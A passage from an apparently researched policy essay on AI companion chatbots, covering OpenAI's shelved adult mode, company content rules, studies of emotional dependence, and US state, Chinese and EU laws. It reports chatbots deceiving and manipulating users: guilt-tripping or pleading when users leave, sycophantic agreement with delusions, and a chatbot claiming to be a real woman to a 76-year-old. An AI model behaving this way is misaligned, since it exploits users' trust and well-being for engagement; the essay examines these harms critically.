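That month OpenAI also announced a panel of outside researchers to advise it on healthy uses of AI, in *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025). OpenAI briefed the panel on adult mode in January 2026, and its members unanimously opposed the plan, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*. Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video* summarises the Wall Street Journal's report of their reasons. The eight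 advisers warned that erotica could make people emotionally dependent on ChatGPT and that minors would almost certainly get access to it. One said the company risked creating a "sexy suicide coach", citing people who had killed themselves after becoming attached to ChatGPT.

OpenAI kept working on the feature but limited it to text. The launch slipped from December 2025 to early 2026, and then again. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026), which draws partly on reporting by the Financial Times, describes several problems. Engineers struggled to get reliable erotica from models they had trained to avoid it, and when they added sexual material to the training data, the models also produced scenes of incest and bestiality that were hard to filter out. Some employees doubted that erotica served the company's mission. Some investors saw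 a "relatively small upside" for the risk to OpenAI's reputation.

OpenAI shelved adult mode indefinitely in late March 2026. It told the Financial Times that it first wanted to do long-term research on sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment. Newser's *OpenAI Drops Plan to Release Erotic Chatbot* (2026) says the lack of hard data on those effects was part of the reason. In September the feature still had no launch date, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026), a column in a Brazilian newspaper.

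As of early December 2026, OpenAI doesn't appear to have published any of this research. Its 2025 work with MIT can't substitute for it, because the trial assigned some people to have personal conversations but didn't assign anyone to have sexual ones, and OpenAI advised against generalising from the results.

OpenAI could run the missing study more easily than almost anyone else. It could invite verified adults to apply for adult mode, admit a randomly chosen half, and compare the two groups' loneliness, dependence and time with other people six months later. The other half would wait for access, so nobody would lose a chatbot partner they already had. Detecting a difference of d = 0.05 would take about 6,300 people per group, by the formula used earlier for the companion trials.

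In practice many of those admitted would never use the feature. If only a fifth did, an effect of 0.05 among them would shrink to 0.01 across the whole group, and the number needed would rise 25-fold:

2 × (2.8 / 0.01)² ≈ 157,000 people per group

A university would struggle to recruit that many volunteers, but ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users when Altman made his promise. The trial would show the effect of access only on adults who wanted it, but they are also the people a launch would mainly affect.

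### How each kind of rule fits the evidence

| Rule | Closest evidence | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| No explicit text for adults | Studies of pornography and sexual aggression, with disputed results | Written erotica, and dependence on a chatbot |
| No romantic roleplay for minors | Surveys and trials of adults who use companion chatbots | Nearly everything about minors |
| No extreme or glorified gore | Small or negligible effects of violent games on minor aggression | Gore as distinct from other violence |
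| No encouragement of emotional reliance | Experiments on needy farewells and on warmer chatbots | Lasting harm to well-being |

The ban on explicit text for adults has the least evidence to support it. The research on pornography doesn't establish that non-violent material causes sexual aggression. OpenAI's advisers worried about dependence, which is a more plausible harm. De Freitas's small survey found that Replika users in romantic relationships with their chatbots felt closer to them than users in friendships did. Erotic chats might strengthen that closeness.

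That argument applies to a chatbot that plays the user's lover, but not to a story about two strangers on a train, because the story gives the reader no partner to depend on. Anthropic bans both, and OpenAI's example concerns the story. Companies that accepted the advisers' reasoning could allow explicit fiction and still refuse ongoing erotic roleplay with the same character.

The danger behind the "sexy suicide coach" remark is real, but banning erotica is a poor way to prevent it. The Raines' complaint alleges no romance, and the danger in Sewell Setzer's case was partly that nothing interrupted the romance. Making chatbots drop their character whenever a user mentions suicide would help in romances, adventures and homework sessions. Adult mode would have made this safeguard more important, because more people would have been talking to a character.

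The ban on romantic roleplay for minors is almost entirely a precaution. Researchers have barely studied teenagers with chatbot partners, so nobody knows whether the ban prevents much harm. It is still easier to defend than the ban for adults, because teenagers find it harder to resist pressure to stay and may have no human relationship to compare the chatbot with. An unnecessary ban would also only make them wait a few years.

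OpenAI's developer policies treat romantic and violent roleplay for teenagers alike, but the evidence on the two is very different. If stories affect teenagers as games do, the follow-up studies of violent games are good evidence that ordinary violent stories are unlikely to do much harm. No comparable studies exist for romance, which might be harmless or worse than anything in the games research. A company that followed the evidence would probably be stricter about romance than about an adventure story with some fighting. It would still refuse violent roleplay involving self-harm or a real classmate.

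Companies' tolerance of ordinary violence for adults fits the research fairly well. Anthropic's exception for violence that someone glorifies or trivialises is harder to support with data. Grand Theft Auto V thoroughly trivialises violence, and the eight-week German trial found no lasting harm from playing it, though the trial could have missed a small effect. In Ferguson's re-analysis, violent games were more strongly related to desensitisation than to aggression, so desensitisation is the better argument for limiting gore. But neither company explains why extreme gore should be safe in an artistic context and harmful outside one, and literary merit probably doesn't much change how a reader reacts to gore.

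Rules against encouraging emotional reliance have the best support. In randomised experiments, "before you go" messages kept people in the chat and warmer chatbots left people sadder at parting, though four weeks with a warmer chatbot didn't change their emotional or social health. The evidence therefore shows that these behaviours affect users, but not yet that they do lasting damage. That seems enough to justify a narrow rule, because users lose almost nothing if a companion stops pleading with them to stay, whereas they lose a great deal if an app deletes it.

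Such a rule would also be fairly easy to check, because a company can examine the chatbot's replies rather than users' messages, as De Freitas's team did when users said goodbye. Detecting dependence in users' messages produces many false alarms, as Nguyen's data showed.

Anthropic's policy has rules of this kind, but they are loosely worded. It bars products that use "manipulative, or deceptive techniques to distort behavior by impairing decision-making", which might cover a chatbot that begs. A separate clause covers deceptive techniques only if the developer intends emotional harm, so it doesn't apply to a developer who just wants longer sessions. The policy governs people who use Claude and build products on it, so these gaps don't show how Claude behaves. In Common Sense's tests, Claude consistently pointed dependent users towards other people.

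OpenAI has a broader commitment, which also covers adults, to optimise replies for the user's benefit and not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". This matches the evidence better than anything in its rule on erotica, but only OpenAI has the data to show whether it keeps the commitment.

The teen version of ChatGPT shows how a company can meet a rule about a theme but fall short of one about behaviour. OpenAI promised less "friend"-like behaviour when it launched the product, according to the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*. In tests by Common Sense, which runs the institute, the chatbot kept blocking explicit sexual roleplay, but its friend-like manner hardly changed.

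OpenAI also kept ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations in the teen version. O'Leary argues that memory helps the system detect worrying patterns and support long learning projects. It could also lead teenagers to confide in a chatbot they had used for homework. Switching memory off for a random half of consenting teenage users, while leaving the safety systems unchanged, would show which effect is larger.

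In *OpenAI built a safer ChatGPT, just not for you* (2026), technology commentator Mike Elgan asks why adults don't get the same protections. He notes that OpenAI bars the teen version from suggesting that it has personal feelings for the user, and calls the launch an admission that the company knows its chatbot harms adults. A precaution for 13-year-olds isn't an admission of that, but Elgan is right that this protection has little to do with age. Thongbue Wongbandue was 76 when he set out to visit a chatbot that had told him it was a real woman. Kirk's warm chatbots, which would talk about their supposed feelings, also made adults more attached.

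### Reasons that don't depend on measured harm

Companies have other reasons to restrict sexual content, and some of them are good ones. A weak effect size doesn't answer them.

The most serious concern is sexual material involving children. *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse* describes a new detection tool that OpenAI released in November 2026. Anthropic has a separate rule against sexualising minors, "including in fictional settings or via roleplay", which would still apply if it allowed erotica between adults. But banning all erotica makes that rule easier to enforce. In an erotic roleplay, a user can describe a character as a schoolgirl and then insist that she is 19. Under a ban on all erotica, the model should refuse whatever her age. The incest and bestiality that appeared in OpenAI's experiments suggest that its filters were not ready to separate permitted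 erotica from prohibited material.

Consent matters most when the roleplay depicts a real person. *OpenAI shelves plans for erotic chatbot* (2026) describes the worldwide condemnation of xAI after people used Grok to make fake sexual images of real people, including children. TechSpot cites that scandal as a good reason for OpenAI's investors to worry about adult mode. The victims were wronged whether or not anyone who saw the images became more aggressive. However, adult mode was to be text only, and OpenAI had already ruled out sexual deepfakes when it wrote about a grown-up mode. A ban on sexual content about real people without their consent would protect them without restricting stories about invented people.

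Failed age checks are a stronger objection to OpenAI's adult mode than to letting adults use chatbots for erotica in general. OpenAI planned to rely on age prediction, which had been wrong too often to keep teenagers out. It could instead have asked everyone who wanted erotica to prove their age. That would have let fewer minors through, but some adults would have refused to link an identity document to their sexual conversations.

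One of the three stated goals of OpenAI's Model Spec is to maintain the company's "license to operate" by protecting it from legal and reputational harm. OpenAI is entitled to decide that erotica isn't worth that risk, but reputation depends on what embarrasses people, which may differ from what hurts them. A sexually explicit story is more likely to make headlines than a gory one, so a company guided by reputation will be stricter about sex even if the two are equally harmless.

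Precaution is the best general argument for having delayed the launch. It is easier to release a feature later than to withdraw it once people have grown attached, as Replika learned when it removed erotic roleplay. This justifies waiting for evidence, as long as someone is collecting it. If OpenAI never does the research it promised, the delay becomes a permanent ban that nobody has had to justify. The same caution would apply to long-running platonic companions, which companies have been much quicker to allow.

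### Whether adults should decide for themselves

Restricting adults for their own good is paternalistic, and many people think it needs a stronger justification than restricting them to protect others. By that standard, companies have their priorities backwards. They give adults more freedom with violent fiction, where the feared harm falls mostly on other people, than with erotic chats, where it falls mostly on the user.

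Some users object for artistic reasons. In one thread on OpenAI's user forum, a poster asked the company to "Stop Sterilizing Art" and offer an age-verified adult mode. A romance novelist has as much reason to write a sex scene as a thriller writer has to write a murder, but under OpenAI's rule only the romance novelist has to work around the software.

There are good replies to this objection. A company that declines to write erotica isn't a censor, because adults can get it elsewhere. People who become dependent may also lose some of the freedom the objection is meant to protect, like the users who told Chen and Hiniker that their relationship with a chatbot was a drug they couldn't quit. The harm may also reach other people. Fortune (2025) quotes a researcher who worried about real-world relationships if chatbots already prone to flattery offered explicit content around the clock.

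Whether a ban on one chatbot reduces dependence depends on where its users go instead. The Next Web notes that smaller companies under less scrutiny already sell AI erotica. Suppose 1,000 adults want erotic chats, and 2% of them would become dependent if ChatGPT provided them. If ChatGPT refuses, 300 turn to companion apps with a 6% risk, and the rest give up. All these numbers are invented:

with access: 1,000 × 0.02 = 20 people dependent

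with a ban: 300 × 0.06 = 18 people dependent

The ban barely helps, and if 400 people turned to the other apps, it would do more harm than good, with 24 cases under the ban compared with 20 with access to adult mode. But ChatGPT is so widely used that adult mode might also attract people who would never have looked for a girlfriend app. If 500 such people used it, at the same 2% risk, the number of cases with access would rise to 30.

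Nobody has measured any of these rates. The share of people who would go elsewhere is probably the easiest to measure, since a survey of people whose requests for erotica ChatGPT refused could estimate it within weeks. The risk may well be higher on companion apps than on ChatGPT, since several of those apps often respond to goodbyes with manipulative messages.

A company could also allow sexual content in stages. It could start with explicit stories about invented adults, which carry little risk of attachment, and hold back erotic roleplay with a long-term chatbot partner until it had results from a trial. It would still need reliable proof of users' ages and working filters to block sexual material involving children.

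## Whether laws match the evidence

A company can refuse to write erotica for almost any reason, but under the First Amendment an American state needs a reason that courts will accept before it can forbid it. The amount of evidence courts demand has depended largely on whether the speech is about sex or violence.

### How much proof courts ask for

In 1965 Sam Ginsberg, a Long Island shopkeeper, sold "girlie" magazines to a 16-year-old boy. Adults could buy the same magazines, but New York prohibited selling sexual pictures "harmful to minors" to anyone under 17. In *Ginsberg v. New York* (1968), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld his conviction, although the majority called it "very doubtful" that the legislature's belief in the harm was an accepted scientific fact and noted that studies had neither demonstrated nor disproved a causal link. Obscenity has no First Amendment protection, and a state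 may define it more broadly for children, so the legislature's belief only had to be "not irrational".

In a footnote, the Court cited a psychiatrist who thought that reading pornography was less dangerous than society's permitting it, because permission implies approval. An experiment that assigned some teenagers to read pornography could not test that claim.

California tried a similar approach to violence in 2005. It barred shops from selling or renting violent video games to minors, with fines of up to $1,000, and took much of its definition of such games from obscenity law. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), a U.S. Supreme Court majority refused to extend the First Amendment's exception for obscenity to violence. Justice Antonin Scalia pointed out that Hansel and Gretel kill their captor by baking her in an oven, and that America has no tradition of keeping such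 stories from children. California therefore had to pass strict scrutiny, which requires a compelling interest and a narrowly drawn law. Because the state bore the risk of uncertainty in the research, the majority wrote, "ambiguous proof will not suffice".

California conceded that it couldn't show a direct causal link between violent video games and harm to minors. The majority also repeated a lower court's criticism that nearly all the research was correlational, which overlooked the many laboratory experiments that had randomly assigned people to games. Its criticism of what those experiments measured was stronger. In one study, children who had just played a violent game were more likely to complete "explo_e" as "explode" than as "explore", and the Court did not consider preventing this a compelling state interest.

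The law also left out too much. The psychologist Craig Anderson, whose research California relied on, had testified in a similar case that violent games had about the same effect as violent television. He had also acknowledged similar effects from Bugs Bunny cartoons, Sonic the Hedgehog and a picture of a gun. California restricted none of these, and the Court held that this alone was enough to defeat the law. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2011) summed up that part of the ruling as "A Failure of Proof". Later research wouldn't have helped California, because the follow-up studies found an average association of only 0.06 to 0.08.

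In *Free Speech Coalition, Inc. v. Paxton* (2025), six justices of the U.S. Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring commercial websites to verify that visitors are adults if more than a third of the site's content is sexual material harmful to minors. They reasoned that the law burdened adults only incidentally, so it had to meet only a lighter test, intermediate scrutiny. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Upholds State Age-Verification Requirement for Certain Websites* (2025) notes that the Court applied a stricter test to a federal law on online sexual content in 2004.

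The bill's sponsors had claimed that pornography is addictive and affects brain development, but the outcome of the case didn't depend on whether they were right. Even Justice Elena Kagan, who dissented because of the burden on adults, wrote that "no one doubts" such material can cause children great harm. Texas could also leave search engines out of its law, whereas leaving out cartoons was one reason California's law failed.

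| Case | Material kept from minors | What the state had to show | State of the evidence | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Ginsberg* (1968) | Sexual magazines | A belief in harm that was not irrational | No causal link demonstrated or disproved | State |
| *Brown* (2011) | Violent games | A compelling need and a narrow law | Many studies, with small and disputed effects | Game industry |
| *Paxton* (2025) | Sexual websites | An important interest, without burdening much more speech than necessary | Harm not in dispute | State |

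California had far more research to support its law than New York had in 1968, but it lost in court. American law makes sexual material easier to restrict than violent material because of how courts have historically defined obscenity, not because anyone has found that sexual material does more harm.

### Twelve state laws

*What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) counts twelve states with laws on companion chatbots at the start of September. The laws in New York, California and Hawaii are in force, and the other nine take effect in 2027. All twelve require companies to disclose that the chatbot is an AI, detect suicidal thoughts and refer the user to help.

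Every state except New York and Rhode Island adds duties for minors. Companies must generally block sexually explicit content, limit tricks that prolong use, such as points and rewards, prevent emotional manipulation, and give parents some control. Most of these duties apply only if the company knows or has reason to know that the user is a minor. Colorado and Georgia also require companies to make a reasonable effort to estimate users' ages, though in Georgia the effort need only be proportionate to the risk of sexually explicit features.

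The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) is one of the narrower laws. For users the company knows are minors, the chatbot must disclose that it is an AI and suggest a break at least every three hours. The company must also take reasonable measures to prevent the chatbot from producing sexually explicit *images* or telling the minor to engage in sexually explicit conduct. SB 243 doesn't prohibit romantic roleplay, so it doesn't stop a company from offering a 15-year-old a chatbot boyfriend. The Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, warns that it may be hard to tell which general-purpose chatbots the law covers.

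Connecticut's law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, goes much further, though not as far as some lawyers have reported. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) said it prohibits companions for under-18s if they are foreseeably "capable of" any of several harmful exchanges, including romantic ones. Tobey and colleagues at the firm repeated this in September. Such a rule could amount to a ban, because a determined teenager can probably get almost any general-purpose chatbot to write a love scene. Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed a bill with a similar test in October 2025 for that reason.

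The "capable of" wording matches the Connecticut General Assembly's (2026) analysis of an earlier version of the bill. The enacted law, *Public Act No. 26-15* (Connecticut General Assembly, 2026), instead requires companies to take measures that "meet or exceed industry standards" to prevent the listed exchanges. A company that takes those measures hasn't necessarily broken the law if a teenager still gets past them.

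A standard based on common industry practice is more workable, but it makes the law only as strict as the industry. When De Freitas and colleagues tested companion apps, more than half of the replies to goodbyes on PolyBuzz and Talkie were manipulative. If courts apply that standard, the law won't change much.

Connecticut's list covers "any romantic, erotic or sexually explicit interaction" with a minor. It isn't clear whether that includes helping a 16-year-old write a love scene between two fictional soldiers. The list is narrower on violence. It covers encouraging a minor to commit violence, but not violent stories.

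The list also includes eight manipulative techniques, such as faking loneliness or guilt when a minor tries to leave, encouraging the minor to keep secrets from parents, isolating the minor from friends, and asking for money to keep the relationship going. The techniques closely resemble what Chen and Hiniker's participants described.

The clause has two gaps. It covers techniques "intended to extend interaction", so a company could argue that nobody intended its chatbot's clingy replies, which emerged from training. The list also doesn't name the "before you go" hook, the most effective reply in De Freitas's experiment. Connecticut could apply the clause to it only by showing that the company designed it to discourage users from taking a break.

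Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 5 in Five* points out that Connecticut's law doesn't define "inappropriate emotional dependence," so companies will have to guess how it differs from ordinary affection. Only the attorney general can enforce Connecticut's rules, whereas California lets someone harmed by a violation sue for at least $1,000.

### Congress, China and Europe

Congress has considered both milder and stricter rules than these. The CHATBOT Act, which Senators Ted Cruz and Brian Schatz introduced in April 2026, would let parents set time limits and turn off rewards and push notifications. The GUARD Act, a Senate bill from October 2025, proposed barring AI companions for minors altogether.

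China's first rules on companion services took effect on 15 July 2026. Sixth Tone's *China Bans AI Romantic Partners, Virtual Relatives for Minors* (2026) reports that companies may not offer minors a virtual partner or a virtual relative. The ban on relatives is unusual. Banning both fits the evidence on displacement better than banning partners alone, because a chatbot grandmother can also take up time that a child would have spent with people. Services also may not cater to users so much that they induce dependence and damage real relationships. If a user seems overly reliant, the platform must send a reminder every two hours.

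The ban on chatbot partners applies only to minors, but some adults lost companions too. On the day the rules took effect, Alibaba shut down the companion feature on its chatbot Qianwen, and ByteDance discontinued the one on Doubao. ByteDance gave users three months to move their data to a sister app, which was kinder than Replika's overnight change in 2023. Other chatbot companies then reported an influx of users from both services and began asking for identity documents. The influx is some evidence that people who lose a companion look for another, although Sixth Tone gives no numbers.

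The European Union's AI Act covers romantic chatbots only through general rules. It prohibits manipulative techniques, and the exploitation of vulnerabilities due to age, if they distort someone's behaviour and cause or are likely to cause significant harm. Since August 2026 it has also required chatbots to make clear that they are AI unless this is obvious. The threshold of "significant harm" is high. An app that keeps a user chatting for another minute by acting hurt probably wouldn't reach it, unless regulators could show that such replies cause serious harm over months. European regulators can also act under privacy law, as Italy's did against Replika.

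### Matching the provisions to the studies

| Provision | Example | Kind of restriction | Closest evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No romance with minors | Connecticut, China | Category | Surveys and interviews with adults |
| No explicit images for minors | California | Category | Disputed studies of pornography and aggression |
| No guilt or feigned loneliness when a minor leaves | Connecticut | Behaviour | Randomised experiments on adults |
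| No inducing dependence | China | Behaviour | Kirk's trial of warmer chatbots, on adults |
| Crisis protocols | All twelve states | Behaviour | Individual cases and safety tests |
| Disclosure and reminders | All twelve states | Behaviour | The death of Thongbue Wongbandue, and interviews |

As with company policies, the evidence most strongly supports the rules against manipulation. The experiments tested adults, but most states apply these rules only to minors. A legislature that relied only on this evidence would protect adults first. Extending the rules to minors is reasonable because teenagers are probably less able to resist pressure to stay, but there seems to be little reason to leave adults unprotected from apps that feign heartbreak.

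Requiring chatbots to disclose that they are software works against deception but probably does little about attachment. A rule against chatbots claiming to be human might have kept Wongbandue at home, and Connecticut and Washington sensibly have one that protects users of all ages. But some of Chen and Hiniker's participants grew attached to companions they knew were software.

Even less evidence supports repeated reminders. Morrison Foerster's *Connecticut Enacts Sweeping AI Law* (2026) explains that Connecticut, Washington and Georgia require disclosure at least hourly for minors and every three hours for adults, while California and Oregon require it every three hours. In the MIT survey of regular users of companion chatbots, more than 90% said their sessions lasted less than an hour. If teenagers are similar, most of their sessions would end before even an hourly reminder appeared. A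 company could easily test reminders by randomly varying how often users see them.

China's reminders go only to users who seem dependent, so platforms have to identify them. Nguyen's chat data suggest that if a company relied on single messages to do this, most of its flags would be wrong. False alarms matter little when the result is a reminder that takes up a few seconds of the user's time, but they would matter much more if the law required platforms to cut people off.

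Crisis protocols address the most serious harm in the case reports, and they apply whether or not the chatbot is simulating a romance. But Adam Raine's case suggests that a referral does not always lead to help. Oregon and Connecticut partly account for this by requiring a further response, in line with clinical practice, when someone keeps expressing suicidal thoughts after the first referral.

California will collect data on the protocols it requires from July 2027, but the data won't show whether they work. Companies must report how many referrals they made. If an app's referrals double in a year, its users may be in more distress, its detector may have improved, or it may have twice as many users. SB 243 also limits the reports to items listed in the law and excludes any information about individual users. That protects privacy, but researchers couldn't use the reports for a case-control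 study or to find out how many of the people referred had a chatbot partner.

### Moral panic and the cost of waiting

Ambrose (2026) argues that many of the nearly 100 state chatbot bills she counted copy measures that had already failed for social media. In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, a report for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, she warns against "moral panic". She opposes age checks for all users, content restrictions, time limits, bans for minors and talk of "addiction".

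The Supreme Court's opinion in *Brown* gave a short history of such panics. In the nineteenth century people blamed cheap crime novels for delinquency, and by 1909 the police reportedly thought films were worse. Radio dramas came next, then comic books. The psychiatrist Fredric Wertham told the Senate in 1954 that no home was secure while crime comics existed, and he considered Superman particularly harmful to children's ethical development.

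This history is a good reason not to treat public alarm as evidence, but a weaker reason to expect chatbots to be harmless, because it includes only the warnings that now look foolish. People also worried about tobacco advertising aimed at children, and they were right. Unlike a comic book, a chatbot can also ask users where they are going when they try to leave.

Ambrose supports some regulation. She writes that recent suicides and shootings "establish a clear need" for effective rules, and recommends better parental controls, standards for conversations about suicide, and more research. She also proposes an optional setting that would let a phone or computer signal to every app that its user is a child. Unlike age prediction, this setting would avoid misclassifying adults, but it would miss every child whose parents never turned it on, perhaps including some of those most at risk.

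Her advice not to "scapegoat sycophancy", a chatbot's tendency to flatter and agree, is harder to accept. Agreement with a user's delusions recurs in the cases of violence linked to chatbots. Developers can also change this behaviour without removing any subject from conversation, which makes it a better target than most of what legislators have tried to restrict.

The case for acting now is that good studies take years. If researchers recruited 13-year-olds in 2027 and followed them until they turned 18, they would have results in about 2032. By then, the children would have grown up without any protection that the results might justify. A legislature that waits for the results is choosing to leave the law as it is until then.

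How sure it should be depends on what a mistake would cost. Let p be the probability that a practice is harmful, H the harm a rule would prevent if it is, and C the cost of the rule if it isn't. Acting now is better on average if

p × H > (1 − p) × C

which rearranges to

p > C / (H + C)

A 1% chance of harm is enough to justify a law if the possible harm is 100 times as bad as restricting something harmless. If the two are equally bad, the chance has to exceed 50%.

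A rule against chatbots begging users to stay would do almost no harm, so it needs little evidence. A ban on companion chatbots for minors could do a lot of harm, because some lonely teenagers may have nobody else to talk to. A ban on romance alone falls somewhere between. The precautionary argument therefore supports some of these laws much better than others, and it isn't enough to justify all of them.

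States could also find out whether their own laws help. Nine of these laws take effect in 2027, so researchers could survey teenagers in those states and elsewhere before and after, and compare the changes. The comparison would fail if companies applied the strictest state's rules everywhere, which would be convenient for them and perhaps good for teenagers.

### Whether the laws would survive *Brown*

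*Brown* matters only if courts treat a chatbot's output as speech. The judge in Megan Garcia's suit against Character.AI declined to do so at an early stage, but other courts may decide differently. If they do, they would test each provision separately.

Rules that keep sexually explicit material from minors are the safest from legal challenge, because *Ginsberg* and *Paxton* let states act without much proof of harm. Those rulings may not cover romance. The law in *Ginsberg* applied to material that appealed to a "prurient, shameful or morbid interest", offended community standards and had no redeeming importance for minors. A chatbot that tells a 16-year-old it missed her all day is not obscene by this definition. Connecticut's ban on "any romantic" interaction would therefore probably have to meet the standard in *Brown*.

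Connecticut's law would struggle in court on the present evidence. The state would need more than ambiguous proof that romance with a chatbot harms minors, and hardly anyone has studied minors. The French trial wouldn't help much, because its participants were adults and weren't asked to have a romance. A court might also ask why Connecticut allows teenagers to read romance novels. The state could answer that a novel doesn't form a relationship with its reader, but a platonic chatbot friend does, and Connecticut allows that too. Still, the law is less selective than California's ban on violent games, because its rules on manipulation also apply to chatbot friends.

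California argued that games were special because players take part in the violence. The Court replied that children had been choosing what happened next in adventure books since 1969, and that all good literature draws the reader in. That reply applies better to a chatbot that narrates a quest than to one that remembers a girl's quarrel with her mother and brings it up the next day.

Justice Samuel Alito might have accepted such a distinction. He agreed that California's law was too vague, but he objected to the majority's confidence and urged caution because a new technology's effects may become apparent "only with time". Chief Justice John Roberts joined him, and Justice Clarence Thomas dissented. All three were in the majority in *Paxton*. Only two of the five justices behind the *Brown* opinion were still on the Court by then, and both dissented. The Court might therefore be more sympathetic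 to a companion law than it was to California's. The American Enterprise Institute's critical commentary *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* warns that the ruling could erode free speech unless lower courts limit it to the facts of that case.

Disclosure rules should be fairly safe from legal challenge, since courts are usually more lenient when a law requires a business to state a plain fact about its product. Crisis protocols that refer people to a helpline should also be fairly safe. But SB 243 also requires a protocol for "preventing the production of suicidal ideation, suicide, or self-harm content". Read literally, that could stop a chatbot from acting out the end of *Romeo and Juliet* with an adult. A rule against encouraging suicide would be narrower and address what the families allege.

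The ban on guilt and feigned loneliness has a better chance in court than the ban on romance, because a state could defend it as a limit on a sales tactic rather than on what a chatbot may discuss. The state could also cite randomised experiments showing that the tactic keeps people in conversations they were trying to end. A judge who followed *Brown* closely would still ask what harm an extra minute of conversation does, and researchers do not yet have a good answer for adults, let alone children.
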